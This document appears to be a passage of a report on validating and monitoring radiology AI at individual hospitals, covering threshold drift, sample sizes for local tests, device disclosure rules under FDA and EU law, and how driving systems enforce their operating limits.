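The Grampian service later used a newer version of Mia on live patients. During the study, the service paused all hardware and software changes to its mammography machines because the earlier work had shown what an upgrade could do (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*). The pause kept conditions steady for about seven months in 2023, but it depended on people following a rule, and a hospital can't put off upgrades forever.

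Mia's maker recommended recalibrating it before the study. The service didn't have time and faced governance constraints, so it used thresholds from the earlier retrospective data. Mia flagged 14.6% of women in the study, compared with 13.0% in that data. De Vries and colleagues suggest that the difference could be ordinary variation or due to a change in the machines' software before the study.

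In this study, Mia's flags could change a woman's care. Two readers first made their decision as usual. If they decided not to recall a woman whom Mia had flagged, staff looked at her mammogram again with Mia's result. These 1,345 reviews led to 55 recalls, which found 11 more cancers. In a silent study, those 11 flags would probably have counted as false alarms. Some of the 1,290 flags that staff dismissed may also have been correct, but the three-year follow-up needed to check wasn't available when the study appeared in March 2026.

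In the same study, the mammograms of 4,992 women (29%) never reached Mia because an old coding error ended a computer session after 30 minutes of inactivity. Another 1,260 reached it but fell under its exclusion criteria. No analysis of scores would have revealed the missing images. To notice them, a hospital has to compare the number of scores with the number of patients who attended.

A much larger German study had more reassuring results. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers 463,094 women screened at 12 sites, including 260,739 whose mammograms were read with AI support. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same share of women either way. The radiologists chose whether to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed. The results also combine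 all 12 sites, so the average could hide a drop at one of them. Radiologists made the final decisions, and they may have corrected for a poorly set threshold without anyone noticing.

### Triage tools in several hospitals

Radiology triage tools check new scans for emergencies and move suspicious ones up the reading queue. A radiologist still reads every scan, so a hospital can usually compare the tool's output with the radiologist's report within hours.

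In *Long-term Real-world Performance of a Pulmonary Embolism Detection and Re-prioritization Algorithm*, Xi, Long and colleagues (2025) compared the sensitivity of a tool that detects blood clots in the lungs across hospitals and patient groups. They used 16,581 scans from a safety-net hospital, which treats patients regardless of their ability to pay, and 13,767 from a university hospital, taken between April 2022 and May 2025. Sensitivity depended on the combination of hospital and type of patient, and was lower for outpatients at the safety-net hospital. It was also lower for younger patients and for non-Hispanic Black patients. A single sensitivity figure for each hospital would not have shown much of this variation.

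The year of the scan had no clear effect on the tool's sensitivity, although its specificity varied somewhat from year to year. The lower sensitivity for some patients therefore looks like a lasting weakness, which a monitor that detects only change over time would have missed. Xi and colleagues found lower overall sensitivity than earlier publications reported, and they suspect that the tool flags too few clots. These results come from a conference abstract, and the vendor's software helped extract the diagnoses from the radiologists' reports.

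Reading thousands of reports by hand takes too long, so several teams have given the job to large language models. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (Flanders, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used nine of these models to check a commercial detector of bleeding in the skull on 29,766 head scans from 14 US hospitals. Radiologists reviewed 1,726 of the reports, mostly ones where the detector and the language models disagreed, and found that 14% were too vague or incomplete to classify. The language models also made mistakes, such as counting a bruise on the scalp as bleeding inside the skull.

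These mistakes affect the detector's apparent accuracy. Flanders and colleagues scored the detector with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On the same scans, the detector scored 0.522 when the answers came from one language model, GPT-4o, and 0.571 when they came from a vote among all nine models. A hospital that changed its language model midyear could mistake the resulting change in score for a change in the detector. The radiologists had also seen the detector's output before writing their reports, which may have made the two agree more often.

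Flanders and colleagues also describe a study of 332,809 head scans from 37 US practices, in which a bleed detector from the company Aidoc flagged 13,569. Radiologists checked the images and reports for a random 200 of the flagged scans. They could estimate from this sample how many flags were correct, but not how many bleeds the detector missed, because it included only flagged scans. The trade report *Monitoring AI in Intracranial Haemorrhage Detection* notes that the detector's results varied with the type of scanner and with image artefacts.

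Small changes in specificity can be easy to detect. Aidoc reports that a fall of 2–3% in specificity doubled or tripled the number of disagreements between its software and the radiologists' reports, and that its monitoring could detect this within about three weeks. Aidoc is describing its own product, but the increase is plausible, because a fall in specificity from 99% to 97% triples the share of healthy patients wrongly flagged, from 1% to 3%.

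That increase is much harder to see if a vendor pools the data from all its customers. Suppose ten hospitals of equal size each flag 5% of patients, and the rate at one of them doubles to 10%. The pooled rate rises only to 5.5%. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) compared separate monitors at each site with a single central monitor, in a simulation using a model that predicts how breast tumours will respond to treatment. The separate monitors detected shifts better, improving the F1 score by between 1.4% and 10.3%. But the best method for sites without reference data of their own reached an F1 score of only 74.3%, so it would miss some shifts or raise false alarms.

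### Early signals and late outcomes

A site can follow several signals, and each becomes available at a different time.

| Signal | When a site has it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate and distribution of scores | Days to weeks | A change in the patients can look like a change in the system |
| Agreement with radiologists | As soon as they report | Radiologists who see the output may defer to it |
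| Share of flags that are correct | After further tests, often weeks | It changes with how common the disease is |
| Missed cases | Days for a head scan, up to three years for a mammogram | There are few of them, and doctors may never find some |

The flag rate is useful early on because it can be estimated reliably from far fewer mammograms than sensitivity can. In London, Service 1 had processed 1,358 mammograms when the team changed its threshold. With that many, the margin of error on a flag rate of 11.3% is less than two percentage points, so the excess over the expected rate was obvious. But at the service's cancer rate, those mammograms would have included only about ten women with cancer, and missing one more would have lowered the measured sensitivity by about ten percentage points.

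A site should also keep the system's scores. Kelly and colleagues did, so they could calculate how many women the system would have flagged in the later weeks at the old threshold. A hospital that stores only "flagged" or "not flagged" can't do that calculation, and it may not notice that scores are drifting towards the threshold until they cross it.

Monitoring software can combine several of these signals. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a simulated trial at two NHS trusts, each of which kept its patient data on its own computers. The service compared features of each chest X-ray with the usual range and flagged unusual images, most of which had quality problems that staff could fix. It also tracked the scores of two AI products with a cumulative sum chart. The chart adds up small deviations from the score expected for that type of patient and raises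 an alarm when the total gets too large. The scores were stable for most findings.

Agreement between the AI products and the human readers stayed level at one trust and rose over three months at the other. Rising agreement could mean that the software suits the patients better, but in live use it could also mean that readers have stopped checking its answers.

These methods work best as prompts to investigate, since either a new scanner or sicker patients can raise the flag rate. The Grampian researchers could tell the difference because they looked up the software version in the image headers. In London, cancer was more common among the women in the later weeks than in the earlier weeks, which makes the effect of the new threshold harder to judge.

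Even when the outcomes are known, short-term changes in accuracy can be hard to interpret. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a COVID-19 diagnostic system whose AUC averaged about 0.70 over its first 19 weeks in use but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 within that period. The same review cites a national sample in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024, mostly without continuous checks for drift. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), whose team has put 17 radiology algorithms into use at the Mayo Clinic, report in *State of the AI* that they found few published accounts of how other hospitals monitor theirs.

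## How a site tests a system before relying on it

The London and Grampian teams ran the systems on local mammograms before the results could affect anyone's care, and found that the thresholds were wrong. Any hospital can attempt this kind of site validation, but how much it learns and how soon depend on how many patients it sees.

Professional bodies broadly agree that hospitals should test locally. The American College of Radiology's council has approved the *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which recommends "local acceptance testing", its term for site validation (American College of Radiology, 2026). The Royal College of Radiologists' *AI deployment fundamentals for medical imaging* (2024) sets out minimum standards for the UK's National Health Service (NHS). *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* covers similar topics and was written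 by the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. The American bodies let each hospital decide the size of the test, so the numbers below come from a worked example of a breast-screening unit that sees 5,000 women a year.

### From the envelope to a local sample

The unit can begin on paper, with staff listing the machines, their software versions and processing settings, and the kinds of patients who attend. They then check whether each condition is inside or outside the maker's stated operating envelope, and ask the maker about any that its documents don't mention.

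A site's match with the operating envelope is weak evidence on its own that a system will work there. The Swiss programme's product was licensed for all mammography devices, yet it missed about a third of the cancers on Philips machines. A hospital learns more by asking how many images, and how many cancers, from each machine model it uses went into training and testing. The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI suggest also asking, before buying, whether the vendor will tune or validate the tool on a sample that represents the site. The vendor has an interest in the result of such a test, so the hospital should withhold the outcomes until the vendor returns the tool's scores.

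Next, the hospital runs the system on stored images of its own patients. The safest choice is a consecutive sample, meaning every eligible examination from a fixed period, because nobody can favour the clear cases. The sample should include poor images and any that the system refuses to process. The Royal College of Radiologists says that the patients without the disease should represent the people doctors refer, some of whom have conditions that resemble it. Testing a lung-cancer detector only on healthy chests would overstate its specificity.

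Each case also needs a reference standard, the source the site treats as the truth about the patient. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* (Awais and Rehman, 2026) lists expert review, pathology, follow-up scans and clinical outcomes as options. Radiologists' reports are easier to obtain, but if the radiologist missed a cancer and the system caught it, the site will record the correct finding as a false alarm.

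Reviewing only the cases where the system and the radiologist disagree also saves work, but it overstates the system's sensitivity. Suppose 100 women have cancer. The system flags 85 of them, the radiologists recall 80, and 75 are on both lists. After reviewing the disagreements, the hospital knows of only 90 cancers, because it never reviews the ten that both missed. It calculates that the system caught 94% (85 of 90), when it caught 85%. This makes the method a poor way to get a first estimate of sensitivity, though Awais and Rehman recommend sampling disagreements once a system is in use, when checking every case is unrealistic.

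A screening programme may wait up to three years to learn which cancers it missed, so stored images with complete outcomes may come from machines or software that the hospital has since replaced. A thorough validation therefore also uses live images, which come from the current equipment but have no outcomes yet.

### Deciding in advance what is good enough

The American College of Radiology recommends that a practice agree on its measures of acceptable performance before the evaluation starts. Otherwise, a department that has already spent months connecting a product will find it easy to decide, after measuring a sensitivity of 82%, that 82% is acceptable.

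The limits should reflect how common the disease is locally. In *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from European imaging-informatics specialists, Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025) give the example of a tool that looks for blood clots in the lungs on scans ordered for other reasons, with a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 95%. At a hospital where 3% of patients have such a clot, the tool would flag 767 of 10,000 scans, and 485 of those flags (63%) would be false alarms. The maker's own study may have shown a much smaller share of false alarms, because the prevalence in studies submitted for regulatory approval is commonly around 50%. At that prevalence, only 5% of the flags would be false.

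Klontzas and colleagues conclude that deploying this tool would not be advisable, but that seems premature. In breast screening, the great majority of flags are false alarms, and programmes accept this because the next step is another look at the images. A false flag does little harm if a radiologist only reopens a scan for a minute, but it could cause bleeding if a patient takes blood thinners unnecessarily. A weekly limit on the number of false flags, set by the people who will check them, is probably more useful than a limit on the percentage.

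### How many cases the test needs

A common formula gives the number of cases needed to estimate a percentage:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the expected value, d is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. Estimating a sensitivity near 90% to within 5 points requires n = 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05², or about 139 women, all of whom must have cancer. At 8 cancers per 1,000 screens, the unit has to screen about 17,400 women to find that many.

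To estimate a flag rate near 10% to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence, a site needs about 865 women (n = 3.84 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.02²). It can count every woman screened, because measuring the flag rate doesn't require knowing which of them have cancer.

| Examinations | Women with cancer | Margin on a sensitivity of 90% | Margin on a flag rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 | 21 points | 1.9 points |
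| 5,000 | 40 | 9 points | 0.8 points |
| 17,400 | 139 | 5 points | 0.4 points |
| 45,400 | 363 | 3 points | 0.3 points |

The formula is only rough in the top row. The system might well catch all eight cancers, but that wouldn't establish a sensitivity of 100%, because a system with a true sensitivity of 69% would also catch all eight about one time in twenty.

Proving that a system meets a minimum takes even more cases. Suppose the unit requires a sensitivity of at least 85% and the system's true sensitivity is 90%. With 139 cancers, the lower end of the margin of error is almost exactly 85%, so the system would fail about half the time even though it meets the requirement. To give it an 80% chance of passing, the unit needs about 363 cancers, which means examining about 45,400 cases.

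The flag rate, by contrast, is more informative than it may seem. When only 8 women in 1,000 have cancer, nearly all flags are false alarms. If the system flags 10% of women, its specificity must lie between 89.9% and 90.7%, whether it catches every cancer or none. **A small screening unit can therefore measure false alarms quite precisely without any labels, while learning almost nothing about missed cancers.**

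Records from Norway show roughly how long this takes. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used 117,709 mammograms that two breast centres took over ten years. The women had 937 cancers, including those found between screenings, or about 8 per 1,000 examinations. If the centres were of equal size, each had about 47 cancers a year and would have needed three years to collect 139.

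Testing is much easier when the condition is more common. If it appears in 10% of scans, 1,390 scans would contain about 139 cases, and a large emergency department might do that many scans in a few months.

### Silent running and the threshold

Silent running, which the Royal College of Radiologists calls shadow mode, can expose faults that a test on stored files would miss, such as images that never reach the system. It also shows how often the system flags examinations on current equipment. The example unit would need about nine weeks to reach 865 examinations. If it splits its work evenly between two machines and wants the same precision for each, it would need about eighteen weeks.

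If the flag rate is outside the agreed limits, the unit has to work out why. More disease and a shift in scores can both raise it, but in screening the two are easier to tell apart. Doubling the cancer rate from 8 to 16 per 1,000 would add only about 0.6 percentage points to a flag rate of 10%. More cancer could not plausibly raise it to 15%, so the cause is more likely to be the images, the software or some other difference in the patients, such as denser breasts.

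The unit may then ask to change the threshold. Makers don't always allow this, even for products with a CE mark, the maker's declaration that a product meets European requirements. Klontzas and colleagues advise against relying uncritically on the Youden index and suggest setting a minimum for sensitivity or specificity, whichever matters more for the local use. The unit should also choose the threshold on one set of cases and test it on another. The Swiss team had too few cancers to do this.

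A unit with too few cancers to measure sensitivity can still adjust the threshold until the flag rate matches its target. This controls the workload, but if the new scanner has made cancers harder to distinguish, the system could miss many of them even at the target flag rate.

Silent running also can't show how radiologists will respond to the flags. The American College of Radiology notes that some practices do part of their acceptance testing after giving the tool to a small group of users. The system can then affect some patients' care, so this step makes sense only after the silent results are acceptable.

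### Subgroups, devices and the decision

A system's average accuracy can be acceptable even if its accuracy is poor on images from one machine. The text that the American College of Radiology put to its council recommends test images from a variety of manufacturers, models and protocols, with a range of image quality. Awais and Rehman also suggest separating the results by care setting and by clinically important patient groups.

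Few sites have enough cancers to estimate sensitivity separately for each machine. Estimating it to within 5 points on each of three machines takes 417 cancers in total, or about 52,000 screens. Small subgroups can also look bad by chance. If a unit checks ten subgroups and each has a 5% chance of this, the chance that at least one looks bad is about 40%. A poor subgroup result is a reason to collect more cases from that group, and the unit should name the groups that matter most before it sees any results.

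After testing, the hospital can accept the system, change the threshold, reject the system or limit its use. If the results are good on one machine and doubtful on another, the hospital's own IT staff can configure the network to send only the first machine's images to the system. This routing rule is an interlock if radiologists can't bypass it. It is easy to enforce because it relies on a recorded condition, but a wrong entry in the image header can still misroute an image. The American College of Radiology recommends documenting such rules, and its text for the council adds that practices should monitor whether the rules work and decide who has authority to take a system offline.

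### When to test again

The Royal College of Radiologists advises particular vigilance after any change to the AI model, the scanners or the image-processing software (*Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, 2026). The checks in this table apply the sample sizes above to the example unit.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New scanner or new image-processing software | Silent running on that machine until it has about 865 examinations |
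| New version of the AI model | Both versions on the same stored images with known outcomes, then the flag rate on live images |
| New referral route or age group | The estimate of local prevalence and the share of flags that are correct |
| No known change | A scheduled audit, including cancers found after a negative result |

These triggers work only if someone notices the change. A scanner engineer may install an upgrade without telling the radiologists, so the department that books the upgrade should also have to book the test. For updates to the AI model itself, the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI recommend clear channels for vendors to tell hospitals about changes that might call for an unplanned check.

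A site may need to test a new version even when it is better overall. Larsen and colleagues ran versions 1.7 and 2.1 of Transpara, a commercial mammography system, on Norwegian mammograms. Transpara scores each examination from 1 to 10, where 10 means a high risk of cancer.

| | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, all cancers | 0.908 | 0.928 |
| All examinations with a score of 10 | 10.1% | 10.7% |
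| Cancers found at screening with a score of 10 | 642 of 737 | 689 of 737 |
| Cancers found between screenings with a score of 10 | 90 of 200 | 89 of 200 |
| Examinations with a score of 1 | 14,347 | 10,563 |

The upgrade raised 58 of the cancers found at screening to the top score but dropped 11 others below it. For three of those 11, both radiologists had recorded at least intermediate suspicion. Among the cancers found between screenings, 23 rose to the top score and 24 fell below it, so the total with the top score barely changed. A site that compared only the totals would miss these changes.

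The upgrade also reduced the number of mammograms given the lowest score, 1. A programme that assigned one radiologist to these mammograms and two to all others would have had nearly 3,800 more examinations to read twice. The newer version would have been safer for this purpose, since it gave a 1 to two women with cancer, compared with 14 for the older version. All the images came from one model of Siemens machine, so the study can't show whether the upgrade would have had the same effect on other equipment.

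Running both versions of the system on the same images is efficient because any difference in their results must come from the software. The site can also reuse its labelled cases, although old images gradually stop representing current equipment.

### What a small site can do

The most practical way to get enough cancers for a test is to use an enriched sample. Instead of waiting for 17,400 screens, the example unit could combine all its cancers from the past three or four years with 865 women without cancer, for a total of about 1,000 examinations. Sensitivity and specificity don't depend directly on prevalence, so the unit can estimate both from this sample and then calculate what share of flags would be correct at its real cancer rate. However, if it includes only cancers that radiologists found at screening, it leaves out the ones that are hardest to detect. In the Norwegian data, version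 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening but only 44.5% of those found later.

Sites can also pool their data. The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI registry compares AI tools' output with labels that a language model extracts from radiologists' reports, and shows each site how its results compare with national figures. Pooling provides many more cases, but the labels repeat the reports' errors, including findings the radiologist missed. Pooled results apply to a hospital only if the other sites resemble it. Ten hospitals with the same scanner, software version and settings could learn a lot together about that combination, whereas an average over all scanners would hide a problem like the one on the Philips machines.

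A hospital can also borrow a labelled collection from elsewhere. The Royal College of Radiologists expects national collections to make accuracy tests much more efficient, provided the images are exactly like those the system will process in the NHS. If they are not, the hospital has only repeated an external validation.

Simulation can help where real cases are scarce. Engineers can insert artificial tumours into local images, or blur real ones to imitate a different machine. This tests the system on local image processing, but artificial tumours may be easier or harder to detect than real ones, and a good result shows only that the system can find the kind of tumour the engineers thought to make. Simulation is best for finding faults, since a system that misses obvious artificial tumours on one machine probably has a problem there.

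### Should local tests replace external validation?

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *All models are local*, argue that each site should test a system before relying on it. They reason that an external validation supports claims only about the population, facility and period it covered. Patients and equipment vary too much for a few outside datasets to represent every future site, and makers update their models after the study ends. Youssef and colleagues propose testing the system on historical data before each deployment, then running it without using its outputs in decisions, adjusting it to local data and repeating the tests regularly.

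Their main example is a sepsis model from Epic, a supplier of electronic health records. Epic reported an AUC of 0.73–0.83 from three health systems, but later studies elsewhere found 0.60–0.64. The model relies on records of how a hospital delivers care, which vary greatly between sites. Youssef and colleagues say their argument applies especially to models with such inputs. Images contain less information about how a hospital delivers care, but they do contain some, as the portable X-ray machines at Mount Sinai show.

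Youssef and colleagues are right that external validation can't guarantee accuracy at the next hospital. Their suggestion that it may not be necessary is less convincing, because a local test can include too few cases to reveal a problem. A small hospital with a Philips machine might test the Swiss product on eight local cancers and see it catch seven. The Swiss study included 35 cancers on the same model of machine, so it would provide a much better warning. External validation can also eliminate weak products before hundreds of hospitals spend time on them. Adjusting the model separately for each hospital makes testing harder, since it creates many versions, each with fewer cases to test it on.

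Klontzas and colleagues take a more moderate position, recommending local validation in addition to the CE mark. They rate the evidence for this as moderate. They also criticise the present arrangement as "buyer beware" because it leaves radiologists to interpret manufacturers' figures without adequate guidance.

Awais and Rehman propose that each hospital keep a performance profile of its AI tools, broken down by scanner, protocol and patient group. They compare it to an antibiogram, a hospital's record of which antibiotics work against its local bacteria. Departments without data scientists could start with a representative test set, a comparison with radiologists or another accepted reference standard, and a log of alerts, overrides and equipment changes. Awais and Rehman acknowledge that the analogy is weak in one respect, because laboratories test bacteria by standard methods while the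 labels for AI are often late or uncertain. Their article is an opinion piece and gives no evidence that hospitals with such a profile catch more problems.

The most common practical objection to local testing is the staff time and money it requires. Awais and Rehman suggest starting with a team of a radiologist, an IT representative, a medical physicist, a quality and safety lead and a vendor contact. Even if each member spends only a few hours on a product, a department with a dozen products would have to repeat the work for each one, and again after major updates. The Royal College of Radiologists accepts that formal evaluation depends on funding and expertise, which vary between institutions.

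In a 2023 survey of US hospitals, 61% of those with predictive models had evaluated the models' accuracy on local data, and 44% had evaluated them for bias (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025, *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*). Local evaluation was more common among hospitals that belonged to a health system, had high operating margins or developed their own models. The survey covered predictive models of all kinds, so the figures for imaging could differ. It also relied on hospitals' own reports and can't show how thorough their tests were.

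Hospitals that each test the same product on the same model of scanner duplicate much of the work. NHS England's AI Diagnostic Fund, for example, supported AI for chest imaging in 66 hospital trusts through 12 regional networks. Testing sensitivity once per network rather than once per trust would take 12 studies instead of 66, and each study would have more cases. The Royal College of Radiologists has called for a single national system to monitor AI after deployment.

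Networks or national bodies are better placed to measure sensitivity for each combination of product, scanner and software version, because no small site can collect enough cases. Each hospital can then check what only it can observe, including its flag rate, its missing images and whether its equipment matches a tested combination. The Joint Commission's new voluntary certification recognises hospitals for their governance, safeguards, monitoring and training (DHInsights, 2026). It could encourage these local checks, but it doesn't supply the shared sensitivity measurements.

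### How a robotaxi operator qualifies a new city

A robotaxi company can combine the developer's and operator's work, because it builds the system, runs it and decides where to use it. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several US cities, described its approach in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020). Before deploying in a new operational design domain, or set of operating conditions, the company analyses the risks specific to that domain. It then reviews the results of all its safety methods and applies engineering judgement to the facts of the domain. The methods include simulation, closed-course tests and public-road driving with a trained specialist who can take over.

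For self-driving cars, the nearest equivalent to silent running is driving with a specialist who can take over. A hospital can hide an AI score without changing what happens to the patient. A car's perception software can also run in the background while a person drives, and engineers can check what it failed to detect. The car's driving decisions are harder to test this way because other road users react to what the car actually does. Once the software is steering, the specialist's takeovers prevent some of the crashes the company wants to count, so engineers use simulation to estimate what would have happened without the takeovers.

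Self-driving cars also face a far worse shortage of test cases than breast screening does. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, an operator would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. A test fleet of 100 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would take 82 years to cover that distance. An operator entering a new city therefore has to rely on more frequent events, such as minor collisions and hard braking, and on its record in other cities. That record is useful only as far as the cities are alike, much as a hospital can use results only from sites with similar equipment.

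Waymo also judges its own readiness, whereas a hospital testing a product it has bought has less reason to want the product to pass. But Waymo can enforce its decision more easily than a hospital can, because its software records location and can refuse any trip that leaves the approved area.

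## What product documents state and what the law requires

Waymo sets its own operating boundary and enforces it in software. Few laws require makers to do this. Rules on medical AI mostly require the maker to describe the conditions the system is designed for, and leave the hospital to stay within them. Some driving rules require the car itself to hand back control or stop when its operating conditions no longer hold. A rule can therefore require disclosure, a warning or a technical block.

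### What makers disclose about medical devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises AI medical devices and publishes summaries of the evidence behind its decisions. Nearly all of these devices reach the market through the 510(k) pathway, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The maker can often do this without a new clinical study.

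*How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that 93 of 130 devices authorised between 2015 and 2020 had no publicly reported test at more than one site. Later counts cover many more devices and find similar gaps. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the summaries of 691 devices cleared up to July 2023.

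| Item | Devices whose summary reports it (of 691) |
|---|---|
| Sample size | 323 (46.7%) |
| Sensitivity | 166 (24.0%) |
| Number of test sites | 127 (18.4%) |
| Separate results by sex, age, race or another characteristic | 60 (8.7%) |
| Potential risks to health | 42 (6.1%) |
| Demographic make-up of the test group | 31 (4.5%) |

The median number of sites was four among summaries that gave the number. Separate results for different groups were reported for 19.3% of devices cleared in 2021 or later, up from 2.5% of earlier ones, but the share with a reported safety assessment fell from 36.8% to 13.4%.

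*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) covered 903 devices listed up to August 2024. The devices' summaries reported a clinical performance study for 505, stated that there had been none for 218, and did not specify whether there had been one for the other 180. Of the 505 studies, 145 had information on results by sex and 117 by age.

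The most recent count, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026), linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial, including three of the 1,059 in radiology. This is probably an undercount, because the team found trials through registry numbers on the FDA's summary pages and would have missed any study without one. Windecker and colleagues had already found 53 prospective studies, 12 of them randomised, in a shorter list of devices.

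None of these three teams counted how many summaries name the scanners used in testing. For a hospital with Philips mammography machines, the scanner names may be the most useful information a summary could contain. The number of test sites is a poor substitute, because testing at four hospitals with the same scanner doesn't show how a system performs on a different one.

A maker may have done testing that its public summary omits. Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that the FDA also has monitoring channels that the public can't see, and a maker may give customers details that it leaves out of the summary. But a hospital that is still choosing between products can't compare them on facts that only some makers publish. *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries* (Lui and Wang, 2026) proposes, as a hypothesis to be tested, that a summary can contain a lot of technical detail and still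 give outsiders little they can use. Even counting what summaries omit would be harder in Europe because, as Windecker and colleagues note, there is no dedicated public list of AI devices with a CE mark.

### What the FDA requires

US regulations require more from a product's labelling, which includes the instructions for use. Most mammography AI falls under the FDA's rule for software that detects and characterises lesions suspicious for cancer. Under this rule, the labelling must describe the intended patients, the compatible imaging hardware and protocols, and situations in which the device may fail, such as poor image quality. It must also summarise test results by relevant factors, including imaging equipment.

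These are all disclosure requirements. A maker complies by listing the compatible machines, and the labelling rule doesn't require the software to check whether a mammogram came from one of them. The FDA can authorise a device for narrower conditions, as it did with a retinal system meant for a single camera model, but that mainly limits what the maker may claim and sell. US law deliberately lets practitioners use a legally marketed device on a patient in ways the label doesn't cover, known as off-label use.

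A label also describes the product at one moment, whereas the Grampian service needed a new threshold as soon as its machines' software changed. A maker normally needs a new FDA review for any change to an authorised device that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan, which Congress wrote into law in 2022, lets the maker get advance approval for specified changes.

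Under the FDA's guidance on these plans, finalised in December 2024, a plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The guidance covers both changes to every copy of the product and changes that differ between sites. A mammography company could therefore propose to reset its threshold for each new scanner or software version. In the protocol, the company would specify how many local images it needs for the reset, which cases it will keep back for testing, and what sensitivity the new threshold must reach. If the FDA agreed, the company could reset the threshold at a hospital without another submission, as long as it followed the protocol.

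The plan belongs to the maker, so a hospital acting on its own can't use it as permission to adjust the product. The law doesn't require a maker to have a plan, and a maker without one can keep selling a product with a fixed threshold to hospitals where that threshold is wrong.

In January 2025, the FDA published broader draft guidance on AI devices, covering everything from design to monitoring in use. It recommends that makers explain how they will watch for a loss of performance after sale, and it suggests a model card, a short standard summary of what a model does and how well it did in tests. In September 2025, the agency asked the public how best to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect drift. FDA guidance, whether draft or final, doesn't bind makers. Even a company that followed all of it would disclose and monitor but have no duty to block anything.

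### What the European Union requires

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires makers to first reduce risks through safe design, then add protective measures such as alarms where appropriate, and finally inform users about the risks that remain. On a strict reading, a maker that could easily have its software refuse scanners it wasn't tested on should do so rather than rely on a warning in the manual. But the duty applies only to risks the maker has identified, so a maker that believes its product works on every scanner has no reason to build this check.

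The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include most AI medical devices that need assessment by an outside body. Four of its articles directly concern operating limits.

| Article | Who must act | What it requires | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Maker | Instructions that state the expected accuracy and any "known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect it | Disclosure |
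| 14 | Maker | A design that people can oversee, with a way to disregard the output or stop the system | Human control |
| 15 | Maker | Suitable accuracy throughout the system's life, and a design "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults | Performance |
| 26 | Hospital or other user | Measures to ensure use "in accordance with the instructions for use", plus monitoring | Compliance with the envelope |

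Article 14 lets a person stop the system, but it doesn't require an interlock that would prevent people from using the system where it shouldn't run. A radiologist with a stop button still has to notice that something is wrong before using it.

Article 15 comes closer to requiring systems to block inputs outside their operating limits. It lets makers achieve robustness through technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. Refusing a mammogram from an unlisted scanner could be such a plan, but the Act leaves the choice of method to the maker.

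Under US rules, a list of compatible scanners is mostly information for the hospital, but Article 26 requires the hospital to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to follow it. That could mean a routing rule that sends only images from listed machines to the AI. A hospital that controls the input data must also ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. If it has reason to think that use according to the instructions creates a serious enough risk, it must tell the maker and suspend use. These duties all depend on what the instructions say. If the instructions permit every mammography machine, a hospital can comply fully and still miss cancers because the AI performs poorly on its machine.

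These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act itself, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices. Most of them don't apply to road vehicles, because the Act leaves those to the separate law on vehicle approval.

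### Describing and enforcing a driving domain

Unlike medicine, the driving industry has a common vocabulary for operating limits. ISO 34503, published in 2023, sorts the conditions of an operational design domain (ODD) into scenery, environment and dynamic elements. Scenery covers fixed features such as road types, junctions and lane markings. Environment includes weather, lighting and communications. Dynamic elements are traffic and the vehicle's own behaviour, such as its speed. Makers can quantify many of these conditions, for example rainfall in millimetres per hour.

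This lets readers compare two makers' domains, and lets a test engineer check whether the tests covered everything inside the boundary. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract adopts it, and a maker can describe a domain in its terms without building anything that keeps the car inside it. A limit such as "rain below a given intensity" is also of little use in a car that can't measure rain.

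UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, requires that operating limits be enforced. It covers automated lane keeping on motorway-type roads, in which the car drives itself but the driver must be ready to take over when asked. The driver can switch the system on only when seated, belted and available, and only if the system has passed its self-check. The road must ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate oncoming traffic, and weather and infrastructure must permit operation.

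If one of these conditions stops holding, the car asks the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car normally waits at least ten seconds before it slows to a stop with its hazard lights on. This is an interlock with a safe state, and the manufacturer has to demonstrate it before the car can be approved.

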